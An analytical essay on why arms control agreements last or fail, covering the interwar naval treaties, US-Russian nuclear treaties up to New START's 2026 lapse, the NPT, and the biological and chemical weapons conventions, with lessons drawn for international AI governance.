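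The Depression also changed how governments viewed naval spending. In the 1920s they thought that spending less on warships would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s, as Dingman points out, they saw shipbuilding as a way to revive them. Japan's leaders may also have become less afraid of an arms race. American shipyards could outbuild Japan's in 1921 and still could in 1934, but Congress had not paid for a fleet as large as the treaties allowed. Historian John Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, argues that this tempted Japanese naval leaders to think they could build a fleet to rival those of the United States and Britain. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Japan's expected payoff from ending mutual restraint had risen.

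Weak verification and new technology are less convincing explanations for Japan's withdrawal. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded the agreed limits while the treaties were still in force, and Fanning says outsiders could check battleships much more easily than the many smaller types of ship. But Japan left openly, with the required notice, and not because anyone had exposed a violation. Better inspection might have made the limits more effective without making them last longer.

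Japan's navy left the Washington treaty because it wanted more of the ships the treaty limited, not because it thought new technology had made them out of date. In 1935 the negotiators were divided over parity, and Japan went on to build the world's largest battleships. The 1930 conference paid little attention to aircraft carriers, which became the most important ships of the Second World War, but the Washington treaty had already capped them and provided for a conference on technical changes after eight years.

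### Was it a failure?

The naval treaties fell far short of what American leaders promised. President Warren Harding said on the eve of the Washington conference that war "must never happen again", and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes said the naval treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments.

The Washington treaty did much better as a legal agreement. It took effect in August 1923 and stayed in force for more than thirteen years, until the first date a party could end it. Governments scrapped ships as it required. The treaty allowed each party to convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers, though Fanning calls the building holiday a sham because Britain and the United States made such conversions.

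Comparing capital ships with cruisers is a better test of the limits than imagining a world without war, because the same governments built both in the same years, with the same budgets and rivals. They built very few capital ships, whose numbers were limited from 1922, and many cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until 1930. This suggests that the limits changed what navies built, though some of the money may have moved from capital ships to cruisers.

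The number of battleships the treaty prevented is harder to estimate. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* counts more than 200 warships of all kinds under construction in 1921. Costlow argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. Japan couldn't afford its planned fleet, Congress wanted to balance the budget, and since 1919 the British government had told its armed forces to expect no great war for ten years. If Costlow is right, the tonnage navies scrapped exaggerates the treaty's effect.

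Other critics think the treaties did harm. Goldstein and Maurer write that the treaties made Britain and the United States rearm too slowly in the 1930s. Costlow adds that a Japanese government paper of September 1941 favoured attacking soon, before the American navy became too strong. But Congress kept the American fleet below the limits for years, so the limits themselves can't have been what held it back. Costlow answers that legislators put off paying for ships because they hoped the next conference would make the ships unnecessary. That is plausible, but the wish to save money would also have led them to delay.

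Opinions of the treaties have tended to follow the politics of the day. May recalls that commentators praised Hughes's boldness in the 1920s but by the 1940s were citing the conference as an example of wishful thinking. In the early Cold War, sceptics of nuclear arms control used the conference to argue for strict enforcement. As the Soviet military weakened, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presented the treaties as an example of how arms control benefits both sides.

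### Did the incentives have to change first?

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* uses the case to argue against trying to build international institutions before very powerful AI arrives. In Leicht's account, reasonable arguments did nothing to stop the naval race after the First World War. Agreement became possible only when political incentives shifted, because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Leicht expects AI agreements to come about the same way, as narrow responses to a crisis or to a race that has become too expensive, and thinks policy experts should prepare for those moments.

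Costlow's evidence about budgets supports this account, but it leaves out how much deliberate politics contributed to the shift. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Harding advocated completing the American building programme both as a candidate and through his first hundred days as president. Senator William Borah then campaigned for a conference and tried to cut naval funding. Peace groups built public support, and both houses of Congress passed a version of Borah's resolution. The British naval minister, Lord Lee, also hinted to Washington that agreement would become harder if Britain renewed its alliance with Japan.

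Hughes then overruled his own admirals, who wanted a larger fleet, and opened the conference with a detailed plan naming the ships each navy should scrap. The offer was so popular that the other delegations could not easily reject it. The agreements on bases and on the British alliance made the naval ratio acceptable to Japan and the United States. These measures would have failed if all three governments had been eager to pay for a naval race. But financial pressure alone was not enough, since it already existed in 1919 and 1920, when President Woodrow Wilson refused to hold a conference.

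The later conferences also suggest that diplomacy mattered. Governments wanted to save money in 1927 too, but they prepared badly for the Geneva conference, and their leaders risked little prestige on it. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* says the governments concluded afterwards that technical specialists should only advise. Before the 1930 conference, the American and British leaders worked out the outline of a compromise on cruisers, and sent senior politicians to negotiate. The Depression had begun by then, so better preparation wasn't the only difference.

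Despite this objection, Leicht's practical advice still holds, which is to keep short, workable proposals ready for a moment when leaders suddenly want them. Hughes had one ready on the day the conference opened, in the form of a list of ships to scrap.

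## Why did nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow end?

The naval treaties gave nobody the right to inspect a foreign shipyard. The first limits on American and Soviet nuclear forces, in 1972, also involved no inspectors, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. By 1988 each country had inspectors living outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States and Russia have had no legally binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces since 5 February 2026.

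| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen near existing numbers | Satellites | Expired after five years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
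| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, plus inspections until 2001 | The United States alleged a violation and withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections, exchanges of data | Expired after fifteen years |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | As START I, until Russia suspended its part in 2023 | Expired after fifteen years |

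A treaty remains in force after a violation. A government can lawfully end its obligations by withdrawing with the required notice, even if nobody has cheated. A treaty can also expire on a date fixed in advance, without anyone deciding to end it.

An arms treaty can survive a violation, and governments can keep to its limits after it expires. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to demolish the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002 and ended for reasons other than a violation. SALT I expired in 1977, but both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a successor.

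### Leaving the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty made it hard for either country to defend itself against the other's missiles. A government with a good missile shield might hope to strike first and block the weakened retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get past the shield. Limiting defences removed one reason to build more weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage.

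By the late 1990s many American politicians thought the treaty had become a disadvantage. In August 1998 North Korea launched a rocket over Japan, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology was ready. President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, but it refused.

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Bush cited the states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. The treaty left that judgement to the departing government, so the Russians had no legal means of contesting it.

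President Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. During the notice period, the two presidents still signed a new treaty to cut each country's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force.

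The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to carry little risk in 2002, because Russia was too poor to start an arms race and its threat to retaliate was weak. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. That explanation is convenient for him, since Russia had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles anyway. But Russian officials had objected to missile defence for years. By 2018 the United States had installed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

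### Ten years of argument over one missile

The INF Treaty ended slowly, after a violation. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspection rights expired in 2001, as planned. By 2007, Russian leaders were complaining that the treaty bound only two countries while Russia's neighbours, including China, built the missiles it banned.

American officials first raised a suspicious Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. They didn't name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Governments in this position face what scholars call a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence may persuade allies, but it can also show the violator how to avoid detection.

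Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, finally described the evidence in November 2018. The treaty let Russia use a fixed launcher on land to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, the Russians had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

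Russian officials said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and displayed its launch tube to journalists. Their main counter-accusation was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In December 2018, with NATO's support, the United States gave Russia sixty days to comply, and in February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type the treaty had banned, using the same family of launcher that the Russians had complained about.

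The violation gave Washington good legal and political grounds for leaving. But the Obama administration had known about it for years and stayed in the treaty, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, he also complained about China's missiles. The treaty might well have survived the cheating, as the ABM Treaty survived Krasnoyarsk, if both governments had still wanted the ban.

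### New START and the months since

New START stopped working in stages. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Putin complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases after helping Ukraine to attack them with drones. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits, but by January 2025 American officials could no longer say with confidence whether it had stayed under the warhead limit.

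New START allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Keeping the limits after February 2026 would have required a new agreement or a political promise. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year, but the offer did not include inspections (CSIS, *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means*). In January 2026, Trump told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", which the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) took as a sign that he would let the treaty lapse. Washington had still not answered the Russian offer when the treaty lapsed, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

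Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to keeping the limits: Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about having enough weapons as China expands its arsenal. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that agreements between two countries are inadequate when there is a third large nuclear power.

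A third nuclear power makes equal limits harder to agree on. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, both can get what they want only if China has none.

By late September 2026 talks had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a short declaration. It repeats the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no numerical limits (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The leaders also set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always refused three-way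 talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

Some informal restraint may remain, since Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) proposes building on this by having the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promise to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. In September 2022, when Washington and Moscow last exchanged figures, the United States had 659 and Russia 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 490, or 640 if it filled all its silos. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. But the pledge wouldn't limit warheads, so China could keep adding them.

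### When inspection is dangerous

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races cost so much that they should often be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a government could let inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. A CIA report had described this problem by 1951, noting that inspection thorough enough to expose Soviet concealment would also expose American secrets.

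In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. (The results are similar when both can arm.) Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort before it succeeds. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

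Take λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1. The temptation is 8 − 1 = 7 and the expected loss is 2 + 8τ, so monitoring must catch at least 63 percent of unfinished efforts for the loss to match the temptation. If satellites catch only 40 percent, the deal needs inspectors. But suppose any inspection that catches more than 50 percent would also reveal so much about bases and defences that the monitoring state would prefer to attack or build up its own forces. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If a better procedure raised the safe level to 70 percent, any detection rate between 63 and 70 percent would work.

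The INF negotiators found an inspection procedure that both sides could accept. Satellites could count missiles in silos, but INF missiles were small and moved around on trucks, so both sides needed inspections. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet officials suspected espionage, and the Americans eventually realized that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed continuous inspection at only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to protect themselves from embarrassment.

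*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses an earlier negotiation to show how much of this bargaining is political. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require some visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and how the treaty should be worded. Later that year they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

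Neither number came from a technical calculation. Suppose that 50 tremors a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 14 percent of the time with seven visits and 6 percent with three. If better instruments cut the list to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 70 and 30 percent. Scientists can calculate these odds, but a government has to decide whether a 30 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Daley describes how opponents of a ban used that uncertainty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents treated any chance of this as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters replied that this would be hard to do and damaging to the country if it failed.

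Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors in the 1990s shows how easily other governments can misread a refusal to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices mainly because American intelligence could use the visits to help overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The trade-off better explains which limits governments agree to than why they abandon them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of a proposed missile freeze in 1964, and the success of SALT I eight years later, to improvements in satellites. But satellites could still verify the ABM Treaty in 2002, and American intelligence detected the 9M729 missile without inspectors. In both cases, the limit saved less money and reduced risk less than it once had, because one of the two countries wanted the banned weapon for use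 against somebody else. New START fits the trade-off better, since Putin objected to inspectors at Russian bases because of what they might learn during a war.

The 700 pledge would avoid the inspection problem. Russia and China also keep some of their long-range missiles on trucks, but a few uncounted launchers would matter much less under a limit of 700 than under a total ban like the INF Treaty's.

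### Exit clauses and expiry dates

A government can also protect itself by keeping the option to leave an agreement. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that states often don't know in advance who will gain most from an agreement. They can reduce the risk by signing for a fixed term and renegotiating once they have seen how it works. Renegotiating takes time and effort, though, so they shouldn't want very short terms.

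For example, a state expects a limit to be worth 1 a year for the first five years. For the ten years after that, the limit is equally likely to be worth 2 a year or −4 a year. If the state has to stay for all fifteen years, it can expect 5 + 10 − 20 = −5, so it won't sign. If it can leave after five years when the limit turns out to be harmful, it can expect 5 + 10 = 15, so it will sign. Its partner then gets a treaty that may end after five years, which is still better than no treaty, provided the partner hasn't scrapped anything it would urgently need if the treaty ended.

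The legal scholar Laurence Helfer made a related argument about withdrawal clauses in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), which documents more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. He compares an exit clause to insurance that encourages governments to join a treaty or accept stricter terms than they otherwise would. The threat of leaving can also push the other parties to update a treaty or deal with a violation, which may help the treaty last. But if leaving is too easy, parties have less reason to rely on one another's promises.

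The five nuclear agreements give this some support. The ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, lasted almost 30 and just over 31 years. SALT I lasted five years, and START I and New START lasted fifteen each. This difference is little evidence about the effect of exit clauses, because the START treaties had them too. It also partly reflects what each treaty covered, since a ceiling on numbers goes out of date sooner than a ban. The fixed terms also partly worked as Koremenos expected. When START I was about to expire, the two governments negotiated New START, whereas nothing replaced the ABM or INF treaties.

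Even that replacement left fourteen months without inspections. Lewis recounts that the White House proposed a temporary promise not to build beyond START I's limits. The Russians refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors.

An expiry date is riskier when relations are bad. To leave the ABM Treaty, Bush had to give a reason and six months' notice, and take the blame. Trump could let New START expire without doing any of these. Anyone who wanted to keep its limits had to persuade both governments to act.

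### Do limits need equal powers?

Some American policymakers want the United States to build up a lead before negotiating with China on AI. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) sets out the accompanying historical claim that every bilateral strategic arms agreement was made either between countries already at overall parity or after one country decided to accept a disadvantage because it couldn't win.

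The terms of arms treaties appear at first to reflect the relative strength of the parties. The START treaties set identical ceilings, and SALT I followed a Soviet build-up that had roughly closed the nuclear gap. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a lower ratio because it couldn't match American shipbuilding.

"Overall parity" is ambiguous. When the United States and Russia signed New START, they were equals in nuclear weapons but in little else, and the American economy was about ten times as large as Russia's. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers and the United States only 1,710, which American negotiators accepted partly because the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. The INF Treaty left both sides with none of the missiles it covered, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many. Governments accepted these deals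 by balancing one kind of weapon against another.

The 1963 test ban is harder to reconcile with the claim. The United States then had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet both accepted a limit on how they could develop new ones. Defenders of the claim can answer that Britain also negotiated the treaty and that the treaty limited tests, not arsenals. They could also say that Khrushchev knew he was losing, but one can say that of almost any weaker party that signs, so the second half of the claim is nearly impossible to disprove.

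The failure of the 1964 freeze also has two possible explanations. By the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites had improved, as Coe and Vaynman stress, but the two sides were also closer to parity. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead in missiles, and by 1972 most of that lead had gone. Because both conditions changed over the same eight years, comparing the two cases can't show which mattered more.

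McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the policy argument most fully. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead in AI from about eight months to 18–24 months. He argues that Chinese leaders would then want limits on American systems badly enough to accept and keep an agreement. He adds that US–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments.

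The Soviet response to being behind is a poor precedent for this plan. After the crisis, Soviet leaders signed the test ban and agreed to a hotline, but they built missiles as fast as they could and accepted limits on them only after catching up. McGuire can reply that Chinese companies depend on American chips, while the Soviet Union made its own missiles. But he also reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union, so pressure for an unequal deal could reinforce that belief.

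An American lead in AI long enough to persuade Beijing to negotiate could also leave Washington with less reason to sign an agreement. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. Daley warns that an AI race may have no such basis for agreement if the winner can expect a lasting monopoly.

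## Why have some multilateral weapons and environmental treaties lasted?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed to place them under international control. The Soviet government rejected the terms. Eleven years later both countries helped found a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects nuclear sites around the world. Kuhn (2022) writes that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient, so most evidence has to come from individual cases.

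### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began with a panel of consultants who doubted that inspectors could ever police national atomic programmes. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the authority collapsed.

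President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and added two conditions that the Soviet government disliked. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The process would also start with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage.

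The order of the stages let the United States stop after the survey, having learned where the Soviet mines were and given up almost nothing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, secrecy about its research and secrecy about its uranium, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. On 31 December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

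Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. American planners wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result, though much of the policymaking was bad. Baruch, for example, spent months on the veto, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided.

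Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. It is still good evidence against the common hope that a frightening enough technology will make rivals accept strong controls. Many American officials and scientists were frightened, and their government adopted a radical plan, but each side's wish to have the weapon outweighed the fear.

### From owning reactors to inspecting them

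In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an atomic agency in a much less ambitious form, offering to share peaceful nuclear technology. According to the IAEA, twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, presented a draft statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957. The agency might have owned and run reactors in poorer countries, but Robert Strong notes that in practice it became an inspectorate for nuclear projects that governments arranged between themselves. The Department of Energy points out that the agency relies on inspection, the method the 1946 consultants had rejected.

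The weaker design removed the main reasons for the earlier failure. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon or open its military plants. Most inspections would take place in countries without the bomb, and inspecting a civilian power station reveals little about a country's defences. Washington and Moscow also both preferred that no other country get the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, built on this shared interest. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested a device before 1967, but they promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many of them thought the terms unfair, and Argentine officials called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control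 Association's *The NPT at 50*.

Members without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards, which work much like an audit. A government declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and compare their figures with the operator's records. The agency aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of ready-to-use plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can keep such an agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, early detection, and the response to the violation.

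Inspectors who audit only declared material can miss undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. An expert quoted in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* credits the same approach with making later inspections in Iran much more effective.

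Inspectors detected North Korea's violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the response failed to stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992, they found that its plutonium declaration didn't match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and froze its reactors under a 1994 deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision, but it sets no penalty for leaving after a violation. The other members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea is still a party.

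### A permanent treaty with failing conferences

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, after which members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons had a strong bargaining position because they could have made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

They gave up this leverage in May 1995. *NPT Delegates Soundly Endorse Indefinite Extension of Treaty* (Porth, 1995) reports that 175 of the 178 members took part in the conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. North Korea stayed out of the final decision. But the records of the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995) show the Tanzanian delegate saying that his country joined the decision with "understandable reluctance" and still thought the treaty perpetuated inequality.

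States agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1995 in return for promises on disarmament, stronger reviews, and a Middle East without nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the conference could not have agreed on the extension without the Middle East resolution. The zone still doesn't exist, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference because of a proposal for a meeting about it.

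The reviews have since gone badly. In 2022 Russia objected to a passage on the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the final deadlock largely to one sentence, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on the sentence, but Iranian diplomats rejected it and also complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's IAEA-safeguarded nuclear sites.

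Iran was one problem, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognized nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. They worked together to remove specific commitments from the text, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. By the fourth version, a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also gone.

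A failed review conference has no legal effect on the NPT. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said after the latest one that members' obligations remain, although she urged them to take the three failures "very seriously" (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)). Reviews had also ended without agreement in 1980, 1990 and 2005, yet members made the treaty permanent in 1995, five years after the second of those failures. The conferences are therefore a poor guide to whether the treaty will last. They are better evidence of whether the nuclear powers are keeping their side of the bargain, which Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds they support strongly in words but weakly in practice.

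### Did the treaty stop the bomb from spreading?

In the 1960s many officials expected dozens of nuclear powers, but today there are nine. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

These facts don't show what the treaty caused. Suppose 100 countries never want a bomb and ten do. If only the 100 join, no member ever builds a bomb, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

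Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu think this is because the treaty makes cheating easier to detect and therefore riskier, and because it strengthens domestic opponents of a weapons programme.

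Their method is better than a simple comparison, but a government's general willingness to sign treaties doesn't show that it has no interest in nuclear weapons. It could readily sign human rights and environmental agreements and still want a bomb because of a dangerous neighbour. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but almost every other country eventually did, so recent decades also offer few non-members for comparison. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached varying results, and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all.

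Other scholars give the United States most of the credit. Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States has worked since 1945 to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, using alliances, pressure and sometimes threats of force. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller finds that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection. Countries that pursued nuclear weapons anyway tended to be less dependent on it.

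American pressure, rather than a signature on the treaty, stopped weapons work in two American allies, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea signed the treaty in 1968 but started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon afterwards cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, after American officials warned that the alliance was at risk. Taiwan ratified in 1970 but continued its weapons research, and the United States forced it to shut down its main research reactor in 1988.

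But American pressure and the treaty probably reinforced each other. Safeguards gave American officials something specific to demand, and an ally could more easily accept a rule that applied to nearly everyone than a private order from Washington. The treaty also made restraint safer, since a government that gave up the bomb had some assurance that its neighbours had done the same. The evidence doesn't reliably show how much each contributed. If American guarantees were the main reason for restraint, though, the treaty's long record is less reassuring for a period when allies trust those guarantees less.

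### Two conventions, one with inspectors

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons allow a closer comparison. Both ban a whole category of weapons for every member, unlike the NPT, which divides its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | About 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
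| Routine inspections | None | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Best-known violation | A secret Soviet programme with tens of thousands of workers | Repeated chemical attacks by Syria after it joined |

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. His advisers thought such weapons slow and unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear ones. The convention gives nobody the right to carry out inspections, but a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

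The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians. At about the time it ratified, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

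Under the simple model of repeated restraint, the convention should not have survived this. With the payoffs used earlier and a fifteen-year delay in detection, each side would have to value next year at about 95 percent of this year to keep complying. The convention lasted because most members, including the United States, gave up little by obeying it. They did not want biological weapons enough to resume making them, even when they suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. The Soviet government could stay in without giving up its weapons program because nobody could check whether it complied.

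Governments negotiated for more than six years to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and would expose company secrets and research on defences against biological attack. The first objection has some merit, because a factory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and can quickly grow a large stock of germs from a small sample.

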